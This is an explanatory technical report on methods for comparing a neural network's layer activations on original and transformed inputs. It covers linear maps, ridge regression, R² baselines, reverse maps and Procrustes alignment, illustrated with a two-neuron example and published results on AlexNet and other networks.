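# Comparing a neural network's layers on original and transformed inputs: linear maps, Procrustes alignment, similarity scores and linear probes

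## The comparison: one network, one layer, two versions of each input

Researchers compare a neural network's activations on original and transformed inputs to study how its inner layers respond when the input changes. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines the numbers in its input vector using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new vector. This new vector is the layer's activation for the input, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. An image classifier ends with a score for each class. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer.

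Suppose a classifier gives the same label to a photograph and to a rotated copy of it. A middle layer may have produced the same activation for both, produced different activations with the same content, or dropped content that the label did not require. The label alone is not enough to determine which happened, but recording the layer's activations for both versions can at least partly distinguish these cases.

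Most of the tools come from work on comparing two networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys them for the usual setting, in which two models receive the same inputs. Here, one model receives two versions of each input. Neuron 7 in one trained network has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another, but within a single network it is the same neuron in both recordings, with the same connections to the next layer. Comparing activations neuron by neuron is therefore meaningful here, though not between networks.

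### Collecting paired activations

The procedure uses N inputs, a transformation g and a network with fixed weights. The researcher runs the network on each input x and on its transformed version g(x), and records the activations φ(x) and φ(g(x)) at one chosen layer. Stacking the activations as rows gives two N × D matrices, X for the originals and Y for the transformed versions, where D is the number of neurons in that layer. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same original input.

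From here on, each row corresponds to one input and maps act on the right, so Y ≈ XW, where W is a D × D matrix that one can estimate by least squares. Many papers write activations as columns and put the matrix on the left, so their matrix is the transpose of W.

The transformation g can be almost anything. Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, rotated and mirrored images, added noise, shifted colours and covered regions with solid rectangles. They also used a generative image editor to change the meaning of images, for example by turning on a car's headlights. For text, g may misspell a word, or paraphrase or translate a sentence. It may also change the instruction and leave the content alone. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked models "Are there people?" and "How many people?" about the same pictures.

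A fixed 90-degree rotation is easier to study than a random rotation of each image, because if every angle needs its own W, no single W can fit a mixture of angles exactly. Paraphrases are also a mixture of transformations, since each one changes its sentence differently.

### Which position, how to pool, whether to centre

For language models, the first decision is which tokens to record. Cheng and Kriegeskorte took the final token of the prompt, which gives one row per picture or text. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses the tokens of a single query as the rows, computes a score comparing that query under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), and averages the scores over 100 queries. The rows can be paired because the query has the same tokens under both prompts. A paraphrase or translation usually has a different number of tokens, so there is no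 natural way to pair them with the original's, and the comparison needs one vector per text.

Convolutional image networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, have a similar problem with positions. Each convolutional layer produces a grid of positions, with several channels at each. One can flatten the grid into one long row per image, or give each position its own row, with the channels as columns. With separate rows, rotating the image breaks the pairing, because the content of the top left corner has moved. Krey and colleagues therefore reordered the positions to match the rotated picture before fitting their maps, so the maps describe how the channels change once movement across the grid is accounted for.

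Averaging over positions or tokens, called mean pooling, is often necessary in practice. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, noted that early layers of the image network Inception v3 have a few million features each, and for another network, ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over the grid. But a feature that only moves across the image keeps roughly the same average, so pooling can hide a shift that rearranged the whole grid.

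*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that when activations share a dominant direction, the cosine between pooled text vectors rises with the number of tokens, whatever the texts are about. Two translations could therefore score differently just because one is longer. Recording a final state instead is not necessarily safer. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the language model Mamba's final states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Mean-pooled outputs from the same model varied clearly across ten unrelated sentences, with an average cosine of 0.453.

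Centring means subtracting each column's mean, separately in X and in Y. It is useful because activations tend to sit in a cloud far from the origin. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) puts the cloud's centre at a distance of 379 from the origin. The points (one average per token type) lie only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre, so from the origin they all point in roughly the same direction. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. A quick check, used in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), is to average the cosine over randomly paired inputs. If unrelated inputs score 0.9,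 a score of 0.95 for a true pair means little.

How much centring matters depends on earlier choices, such as whether to compare words or pooled sentences. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measures how much neighbourhoods of activations overlap across languages in 21 models. Subtracting the overall mean changed the word-level score by at most 0.010, but it changed the pooled-sentence score by up to 0.127.

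Centring can also remove the effect under study. A new instruction might shift every activation by the same amount in the same direction, and centring X and Y separately deletes that shift. *Dimensional Coactivation for Representational Consistency in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its method detects manipulated faces from features that are active in both the eye and mouth regions, and adding centring cut the detection score (area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance) from 0.91 to 0.46. It is sensible to measure the shift between the two means first, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte did by treating it as the simplest kind of map, and then centre.

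### A running example with two neurons

An example with four inputs and two neurons is enough to show most of what follows. The original activations and three possible transformed versions are already centred.

| Input | Original X | Rotated by 90° | Stretched | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
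| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

Each version equals XW exactly for some W. For the rotation, W has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For the stretch, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 4), and for the flattening, they are (1, 0) and (0, 0). "Rotated" describes the activations here. Rotating a picture need not rotate its activations, and a non-geometric change to the input can rotate them.

### Invariance, equivariance, re-encoding and loss

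Four terms describe what a layer can do under a transformation.

- Invariance means that the activation stays the same: φ(g(x)) = φ(x) for every input, so Y = X.
- Equivariance means that the activation changes by one fixed rule, the same for every input. In practice researchers usually require the rule to be linear, Y ≈ XW. Invariance is the special case in which W is the identity matrix.
- Re-encoding means that the activation changes but the information survives in other directions, so that some map recovers X from Y. The rotated and stretched versions are examples.
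- Loss of information means that distinctions present in X are missing from Y. In the flattened version, inputs 3 and 4 have become the same point.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes equivariance in the image network InceptionV1, which contains a family of ten curve detectors, neurons that respond to the same curve in ten orientations. Rotating the image moves the response from one detector to another, which approximately reorders the neurons in the activation. In convolutional layers, shifting the image shifts the grid of activations, apart from border and pooling effects. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) calls this shift pattern same-equivariance, because the same transformation applies to the input and the activation. A perfect match found after reordering grid positions, as in the procedure of Krey and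 colleagues, is evidence of same-equivariance, not invariance.

Definitions of equivariance differ on whether information must be preserved. Under the definition above, the flattened version is perfectly equivariant because a single linear W turns X into Y without error, even though half of the inputs can no longer be distinguished from each other. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, use a stricter sense, in which the information must also survive a linear change of basis. They point out that tests based on a network's outputs do not separate lost information from information that the network has re-encoded. Testing for lost information requires trying to recover X from Y, since a map from X to Y can fit well even when information is lost. In the flattened version, no map can recover X.

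### Comparing the activations directly

The simplest method compares each pair of rows directly, by their cosine or their Euclidean distance. The cosine of two activations x and y is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The Euclidean distance is ‖x − y‖. For the first input in the rotated version, the cosine is (2 × 0 + 0 × 2) / (2 × 2) = 0, and it is also 0 for the other three inputs.

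| Version | Cosines for inputs 1 to 4 | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Stretched | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 18 |
| Flattened | 1, 1, undefined, undefined | 2 |

The rotated activations show no similarity to the originals by cosine, although they keep all the information and every distance between inputs. The flattened version is the closest to the originals by distance, but it is the only one that has lost information. The stretched version gets a perfect cosine only because all four inputs lie on the axes. A fifth input at (1, 1) would move to (1, 4), with a cosine of about 0.86.

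In the same example, adding an offset of (10, 10) to every activation in X and in the rotated version raises all four cosines from 0 to at least 0.97, without changing the relation between the two clouds. Direct comparison is the right tool for testing invariance once the researcher has accounted for the offset. If the activations differ, however, the researcher can't tell from this comparison whether the layer has re-encoded the information or lost it.

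### Why the existence of a map proves little

Finding some function that turns a layer's original activations into transformed ones is not enough to show that the layer responds systematically to the transformation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, explain that such a function exists whenever φ, the map from inputs to activations, is invertible, however irregular the layer's response. The function is φ ∘ g ∘ φ⁻¹, which recovers the input from its activation, applies the transformation g, and runs the network again.

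Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models that predict the next token, two different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations. The activation is a real-analytic (and therefore smooth) function of the weights, so the weights at which two given prompts give the same activation form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation lands outside that set with probability one, and they showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The result covers activations that come from actual prompts, but the components of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) are not invertible on arbitrary vectors, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) stresses.

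So for almost any language model and any fixed edit to the text, a map from X to Y is guaranteed to exist. A useful test therefore checks whether the map is simple and whether the same map works for every input, including inputs not used to fit it. Lenc and Vedaldi ask for a linear map because later layers apply linear filters to the activation, and because simple predictors such as linear classifiers use it directly. But requiring linearity alone is a weak test when data are few, because a linear map can usually fit any Y perfectly if there are no more inputs than neurons.

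If different prompts never share an activation, as in the theorem, then no information about the prompt is strictly lost, but a reader with limited ability may not be able to recover all of it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to react.

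### Two meanings of "linear probe"

Alain and Bengio introduced probes as linear classifiers trained to predict a label from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Others use the word for models that predict one set of activations from another. Krey and colleagues' probes, for example, predict an edited image's activations from those of the original. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), a study of a robot-control model, linear probes predict a change in embedding vectors. *LatentLens* (2026) describes the tuned lens, a method for reading a language model's intermediate layers, as an affine probe that turns one hidden vector into another.

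In the rest of this report, a linear probe predicts labels and a fitted map predicts activations. The two can give different results on the same data. A label may depend on a single direction in the activation, so a probe can succeed even when a fitted map can't predict how the rest of the activation changes.

### Which changes each tool ignores

Every tool ignores some differences between X and Y. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used these differences to choose among the tools, and Klabunde and colleagues list the properties of many more. (Kornblith and colleagues' regression predicts X from Y, so X and Y swap roles in their formulas.) In the table, "yes" means that the tool gives a perfect match for any centred X when the named change is the only difference between X and Y. The table assumes many more inputs than neurons.

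| Tool | Uniform rescaling | Rotation or reflection | Unequal stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct distance | No | No | No |
| Direct cosine | Yes | No | No |
| Fitted linear map, X to Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes alignment (best rotation or reflection) | Only with an added scale factor | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA (compares pairwise similarities) | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA (rank correlation of pairwise Euclidean distances) | Yes | Yes | No |
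| CCA (finds the most correlated directions) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe trained on X, applied to Y | Only without a bias term | No | No |

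## Fitting a linear map from original to transformed activations

Unlike a similarity score, a fitted linear map predicts the activation of a transformed input from the activation of the original. Researchers can test the map on new inputs, inspect its coefficients, or pass its output to the rest of the network. It is also one of the most permissive tools in the table above, so they need to take the most care when deciding whether a good fit is meaningful.

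### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares picks the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual transformed activations. When no column of X is a combination of the others, the solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

If the columns of X are linearly dependent, many matrices W fit equally well. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) fits linear maps between separately trained networks and writes the solution as W = X†Y, where X† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. This formula gives the unique best fit when there is one, and otherwise the best-fitting W whose squared entries have the smallest sum.

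For the rotated version in the running example, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, and XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Dividing the first row of XᵀY by 8 and the second by 2 gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the rotation matrix. The example is already centred. If the data are not centred, the researcher subtracts the mean of X before applying W and adds the mean of Y afterwards, so the full map is affine (linear plus a constant offset).

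Each column of W predicts one neuron of Y from all D neurons of X, so W has D² entries, which is a million for a layer of 1,000 neurons and almost 17 million for a layer of 4,096. Each input supplies one equation per column, so the number of inputs should be compared with D. With fewer than D inputs, W usually fits them exactly. With somewhat more, least squares still gives large and unreliable coefficients in directions where X hardly varies, because inverting XᵀX means dividing by very small numbers.

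Researchers therefore usually regularise, which means adding a penalty that favours simpler maps. Ridge regression minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² for some λ > 0, and its solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The penalty shrinks W most along the directions where X varies least. If the squared values of X along one of its principal directions add up to s, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients for that direction by s/(s + λ). In the rotated version with λ = 2, the factors are 8/10 = 0.8 and 2/4 = 0.5, so W has rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0). The true map is an exact rotation, but the fitted W also shrinks the two directions by different amounts. Anyone who interprets the entries of W, rather than only using its predictions, should check how they change with λ. λ should be chosen on inputs that are not used for the final score.

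Ridge regression pulls W towards zero, where it would predict the mean of Y for every input. If the layer is probably close to invariant, pulling W towards the identity matrix makes more sense. To do this, one predicts the change Y − X from X by ridge regression and adds the identity to the fitted matrix.

### Held-out R² depends on the baseline

To score a map, the researcher fits W on some of the inputs, predicts the transformed activations ŷ of the others, and computes

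R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − b‖²,

where b is the prediction of a baseline. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means that the map does worse. The usual baseline is the mean of Y, the same guess for every input. Another is the original activation x, which amounts to guessing that the transformation changed nothing.

The fitted map scores 1 against either baseline on all three versions of the running example. But doing nothing also scores well on two of them:

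| Version | Squared distance of Y from its mean | Squared distance of Y from X | R² of leaving X unchanged, against the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 10 | 20 | −1 |
| Stretched | 40 | 18 | 0.55 |
| Flattened | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |

An R² of 0.75 on the flattened version could therefore come from no map at all.

The same thing happens in real networks. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) rotated images by multiples of 90° and learned a matrix that predicts the rotated images' activations from the original ones. They reported R² for this matrix and for the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The last column below uses their figures to calculate the share of the identity matrix's error that the learned matrix removed, 1 − (1 − R² learned)/(1 − R² unchanged).

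| Network and images | R², learned matrix | R², X unchanged | R² of the learned matrix against X unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 0.99 |
| Fully connected network, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.62 |
| ZooBot, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.37 |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 0.48 |

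The convolutional network's activations changed a great deal and in a regular way, while the vision transformer's hardly changed. The two networks nevertheless have almost the same scores in the first column. For the galaxy network, the learned matrix explains only about a third of the change that rotation caused in the activations.

With the mean of Y as the baseline, invariance raises the score, which is sensible for measuring how predictable the transformed activations are. Using X as the baseline isolates the change, but the score becomes unstable when there is almost no change. Reporting both takes little extra work.

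Some researchers use a squared correlation instead of R², as *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) does when comparing a model's activations with recordings from biological neurons. (It also corrects for noise in the recordings, which is unnecessary for a network that returns the same activation every time.) A correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so the ridge map above, with λ = 2, has an R² of 0.918 on the four inputs used to fit it even though each neuron's predictions correlate perfectly with the true values. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

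### The reverse map

A forward fit can be perfect even when information is lost, as in the flattened version. Measuring the loss requires fitting a reverse map V so that X ≈ YV.

For the rotated and stretched versions, V recovers X exactly. For the flattened version, the best V predicts (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The predictions for inputs 3 and 4 are each off by 1, so the total squared error is 2. The squared values of X add up to 10, so the reverse R² is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

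The score is 0.8 even though the layer has lost all trace of one of its two neurons, because the lost neuron varied less than the other. Computing R² for each neuron separately gives 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so it also matters whether a paper pools the squared errors over neurons or averages the neurons' scores. The individual scores are also useful. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* fits ridge regressions in both directions with five-fold cross-validation, and combines the two averages into a score that penalises a gap between them. It then separates the 20% of model units that the biological recordings predict best from the 20% that they predict worst. A similar list for original and transformed inputs would show which neurons' content is hardest to recover.

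Lenc and Vedaldi make the same distinction for pairs of networks in the 2019 journal version of their paper. One set of activations "covers" another if a simple map predicts the second from the first, and the two are equivalent only if each covers the other. In their experiments, layers of the image network ResNet-50 covered layers of the older VGG16 well, but not the other way round.

For some transformations, a strong enough forward result makes the reverse fit redundant. Flipping an image twice restores it, so if Y = XW also held when the starting image was already flipped, applying W twice would return the original activation, and no information could have been lost. The matrix that flattens the running example can't meet this condition, because applying it twice still flattens. Four 90° rotations also restore the image, and Erdogan and Lucic built this structure into their fit by using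 one matrix M for a 90° turn, M² for 180° and M³ for 270°. The argument does not apply to occlusion or noise, which can't be undone, or to cases where the researcher has fitted and tested W only on upright images.

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, combined a reverse map with the unchanged baseline. They trained networks on images from a moving camera so that each camera movement would have a predictable effect on the activations. Their normalised equivariance error, written here with activations as rows, is the average over inputs of

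‖x − yV‖ / ‖x − y‖,

where x and y are the activations before and after the movement. An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means that the map does no better than leaving y as it is. They fitted V on one part of the validation data and computed the error on another. With only 100 neurons, they found regularisation unnecessary.

On photographs of 25 toys taken from many camera positions, a network trained only for predictable responses had an error of 0.030 for the camera movements used in training and 0.039 for diagonal movements not used in training. A network trained to give neighbouring views similar activations had errors of 0.375 and 0.453. A network trained only on class labels had an error of 0.924, so a linear map explained very little of how moving the camera changed its activations.

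The score measures only how predictable the change in activations was, so the similarity-trained network's higher error does not mean that its activations changed more. With complete invariance, the ratio becomes 0/0. In the flattened version, it is undefined for inputs 1 and 2, which did not move, and 1 for inputs 3 and 4. Jayaraman and Grauman also point out that a network that outputs zero for every image satisfies the definition of equivariance perfectly. To avoid this during training, they also penalised the network when a movement's map brought together images that a different movement had separated.

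### Sparse maps on hand-designed features

Fitting maps to study how a representation responds to transformed images goes back to a 2015 conference paper by Lenc and Vedaldi. They began with HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation that was common before deep networks. HOG divides an image into small cells, usually of 8 × 8 pixels, and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each of several directions.

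HOG is a good test of the method because the correct W is known for some transformations. Mirroring an image swaps cells on the left with cells on the right and, inside each cell, swaps each edge direction with its mirror image, so the correct W only reorders the features. Rotating the image by 180° also reorders the features exactly. Rotating it by 90° does so only approximately, because most versions of HOG use nine directions, which do not map onto each other when rotated by 90°.

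Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps on 1,000 photographs and tested them on another 1,000. They predicted a block of 5 × 5 cells from a block of 9 × 9, so that rotated content would not fall outside the input. Even this small problem has about a million coefficients, and plain least squares overfitted badly. Ridge regression did much better, and forward selection, which predicts each output feature from only a few input features, did best. With five inputs per output, only 0.2% of the coefficients were nonzero. Of the three methods, only forward selection found the exact map for the 180° rotation.

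Ridge regression did worse here because its penalty is lower for many small coefficients than for a few large ones, and a reordering has one large coefficient per output. In other layers too, a mediocre ridge score may reflect an unsuitable penalty rather than an irregular response to the transformation.

Forward selection is slow when any input may predict any output, so they also restricted each output cell to depend only on a small neighbourhood around the place its content came from. With neighbourhoods of at most 3 × 3 cells, least squares, ridge regression and forward selection performed almost equally well on a 45° rotation, so knowing where content has moved can largely replace a regulariser. For a 9 × 9 block, the restriction to 3 × 3 cells cut the fitting time from 281 seconds to 13.

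They then tested whether the predicted features were good enough to use. A classifier trained to tell cat faces from dog faces failed quickly when they rotated the test images, but it performed nearly as well as before once they corrected the features with a fitted map. They also estimated how far cat heads were tilted, using maps fitted on pictures without cats. The average error was 14.9 degrees when they rotated the image and recomputed HOG, and 17.0 degrees when they predicted the rotated features with the map. Each prediction took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 18.2 for recomputing. The maps were therefore slightly inaccurate, but they still worked on cats, which were absent from the fitting data.

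### A transformation layer for convolutional networks

A full matrix W quickly becomes impractical in a convolutional network. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, produces a 13 × 13 grid with 384 channels. That is 64,896 numbers per image, so W would have about 4.2 billion entries.

Lenc and Vedaldi avoided this with what they call a transformation layer. It first moves each grid position to its new place, for example to the opposite row for a vertical flip. It then recombines the channels using the same set of small filters everywhere on the grid. Sharing the filters is reasonable because flips, rotations and rescaling act in the same way on every part of the image. With 3 × 3 filters, the number of coefficients for AlexNet's third layer falls from 4.2 billion to about 1.3 million. Krey and colleagues' maps for current image networks also reorder the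 grid, but leave out the neighbouring positions.

Both steps are necessary. In the 2019 version, Lenc and Vedaldi also tried moving the grid positions without recombining the channels, which seriously harmed classification for early layers. The reason is probably the same as in HOG, where a flip moves the response to a diagonal edge to the other side of the image and also switches it to the channel for the opposite diagonal.

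### Results for AlexNet

In their main AlexNet experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi trained the maps to produce correct class labels instead of fitting them by least squares. They transformed an image, ran the network up to the chosen layer, applied the map, and passed the result through the remaining layers. Only the map's coefficients changed during training. This is a reverse map, from the transformed activation back to the original one.

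The table, from the 2015 paper, gives the share of ImageNet validation photographs for which the network's top prediction was wrong. This error was 0.43 on normal images.

| Map placed at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation | Rescaling to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Conv1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Conv2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Conv3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
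| Conv4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Conv5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Turning the images upside down raised the error from 0.43 to 0.75. A map after the first convolutional layer removed the whole increase, but one after the fifth layer brought the error down only to 0.51. Results for 90° rotations were similar, with errors of 0.44 after the first layer and 0.53 after the fifth. Rotations by intermediate angles were slightly harder to correct, probably because the grid positions no longer line up and the layer has to interpolate.

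Horizontal flips needed no map because they barely changed the error. The paper's text groups rescaling with flips, but in its figures rescaling raised the error to 0.61 and the maps removed most of the increase.

In the 2019 version, Lenc and Vedaldi repeated the experiment with VGG16 and ResNet-50. The first few layers of all three networks were easy to correct. Fully connected layers, which no longer have a spatial grid, were harder to correct than convolutional ones. ResNet-50 could be corrected at deeper layers than the other networks, which they attribute to ResNet-50 keeping spatial information for longer.

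### Counting invariant channels

The coefficients of the map also show which channels are invariant. If a channel does not respond to the transformation, its original value best predicts its transformed value, so its coefficient on itself is large and the others are small. Lenc and Vedaldi ranked AlexNet's channels this way. They then replaced the coefficients of the highest-ranked channels with a copy of the channel (up to a scale factor), and counted how many they could replace before classification became more than 5% worse.

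| Layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation | Rescaling to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 54.2% | 55.2% | 43.8% | 99.0% |
| Conv2 | 51.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Conv3 | 62.0% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 76.8% |
| Conv4 | 89.3% | 32.3% | 26.3% | 98.4% |
| Conv5 | 99.6% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 98.4% |

At Conv5, 99.6% of the channels were invariant to horizontal flips but only 18.4% to vertical ones. The architecture treats the two directions alike, so the difference comes from training. Photographs mirrored left to right still look natural and are often included in training, whereas upside-down photographs are rare. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) estimates linear maps between each layer's activations on original and flipped inputs. In networks trained on small images, it likewise finds stronger left-right than up-down equivariance in every case.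 Networks trained to reproduce their input still showed some up-down equivariance without being trained for it.

The transformation layer moves the grid positions before the comparison, so the "invariant" channels are same-equivariant in the sense used earlier. The test behind these percentages also depends on classification, so a channel could pass because later layers make little use of it.

### Reconstruction loss and task loss

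A reconstruction loss, such as least squares, measures how accurately a map predicts the transformed activations, while a task loss measures how well those predictions lead to the right label. Lenc and Vedaldi compared the two losses on vertical flips and found that they could give conflicting results.

At Conv1 and Conv2, sparse regression with a reconstruction loss was a better choice than the task loss. It needed fewer images, predicted the activations more accurately, and led to about the same classification error. From Conv3 onwards, the reconstruction-loss map still had a clearly smaller reconstruction error, but the task-loss map gave much better classification.

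One possible cause was that AlexNet sets negative values to zero after each of these layers, so fitting those values accurately is wasted effort. In the 2019 version, Lenc and Vedaldi tested this by measuring the reconstruction error after that step. Classification was slightly better than with sparse regression, perhaps only because the fit used more images, but still slightly worse than with the task loss. They concluded that squared distance between activations is only a proxy for what the rest of the network needs.

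For instance, suppose that in the running example the next layer uses only the second neuron, to tell input 3 from input 4. A reverse map that predicts the first neuron perfectly and gives zero for the second has an R² of 0.8, but it makes inputs 3 and 4 indistinguishable. If the map instead predicts the second neuron perfectly and gives zero for the first, its R² is only 0.2, yet the next layer works as before. An unrestricted map fitted to plenty of data could get both neurons right. A sparse or regularised map often has to predict some directions poorly, and minimising reconstruction loss means these are the directions with little variance, whether or not later layers depend on them.

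Csiszárik and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation in maps between separately trained networks. They limited each map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Maps trained on the task loss classified better than least-squares maps with the same limit, so the directions with the most variance were not the most important for the task. When they trained a least-squares map further on the task loss, the network's outputs improved and R² fell. Some fall was inevitable, because the least-squares map already had the highest possible R² on its fitting data.

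Later work found a serious weakness in training maps on the task loss, which these results seem to favour. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, inserted maps between layers within each of ten small convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers. For each layer, they tested which layer's activations could best replace its own. The best replacement should always be the layer itself, and with least-squares maps it always was. With maps trained on the task loss, the layer itself came first in only 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers.

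Balogh and Jelasity explain this by showing that task-loss maps often produce activations unlike any that the network normally computes. They trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer, and in most cases the detectors completely separated the maps' outputs from genuine activations, yet the later layers still gave the right labels. This happened even for some maps from a layer to itself, although training had started from the identity map, which was already correct.

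A task-loss map that restores accuracy therefore shows that later layers can get the label from some linear function of the transformed activation, but not that the map has recovered the original activation. Failure to restore accuracy is more informative, as Balogh and Jelasity also note, because the map was optimized to produce the right label by any linear function available. For AlexNet, this makes the remaining error of 0.51 at Conv5 stronger evidence than the full recovery at Conv1 would be on its own. At Conv1, however, the reconstruction maps also predicted the activations well and gave similar accuracy, which suggests that the correction there was genuine.

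As a compromise, Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map by least squares and then running the rest of the network on its output. In their experiments, when such a map preserved accuracy, its output also looked like normal activations. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because least squares may have neglected a direction that adds little to the squared error but that later layers needed. Csiszárik and colleagues saw this at several layers, where accuracy collapsed with a least-squares map but a map trained on the task loss still worked.

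## Procrustes alignment and other restricted maps

An unrestricted linear map can stretch, shrink, mix or delete directions of activation space, so a researcher cannot tell from a good fit alone which of these has happened. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections. When it fits well, the transformation has rotated or reflected the activations without changing the distances between them.

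### Deriving the best orthogonal map

A matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. Procrustes alignment minimises ‖XQ − Y‖² over all orthogonal D × D matrices Q, with X and Y already centred. As Klabunde and colleagues note, X and Y need the same number of columns, which they always have when both are recorded from the same layer.

Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term contains no Q because an orthogonal map leaves lengths unchanged. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the trace, which measures the overlap between XQ and Y.

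The next step is the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. Substituting this and moving Vᵀ to the front, which does not change a trace, gives

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵢσᵢ, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry is 1, which means Z = I. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives

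Q = UVᵀ,

and the smallest possible squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) give the same proof in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* and credit the solution to Schönemann. They align Y to X, so their answer is the transpose, VUᵀ. The lemma prints UVᵀ, but its proof ends with VUᵀ.

For the rotated version in the running example, XᵀY has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Its singular values are 8 and 2, and UVᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the true rotation. The squared distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0.

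If some singular values are zero, Q is not unique. In the flattened version σ₂ = 0, so Q fits equally well whether it keeps or reverses the second neuron's sign. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, some singular values are always zero, so interpreting individual entries of Q is risky.

### Centring, scale and reflections

Centring X and Y removes any constant shift between them. For a given Q, the best offset to add is the mean of Y minus the rotated mean of X, and subtracting both means beforehand has the same effect.

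A uniform change of size needs one more number. The matrix sXQ comes closest to Y when s = Σσᵢ/‖X‖², with the same Q as before. The quality of the fit then depends only on

r = Σσᵢ / (‖X‖‖Y‖),

a similarity between 0 and 1. Its square is the R² of the rotated and rescaled prediction, measured against the mean of Y on the inputs used for fitting. (Linear CKA also starts from the matrix XᵀY, but it squares the singular values.)

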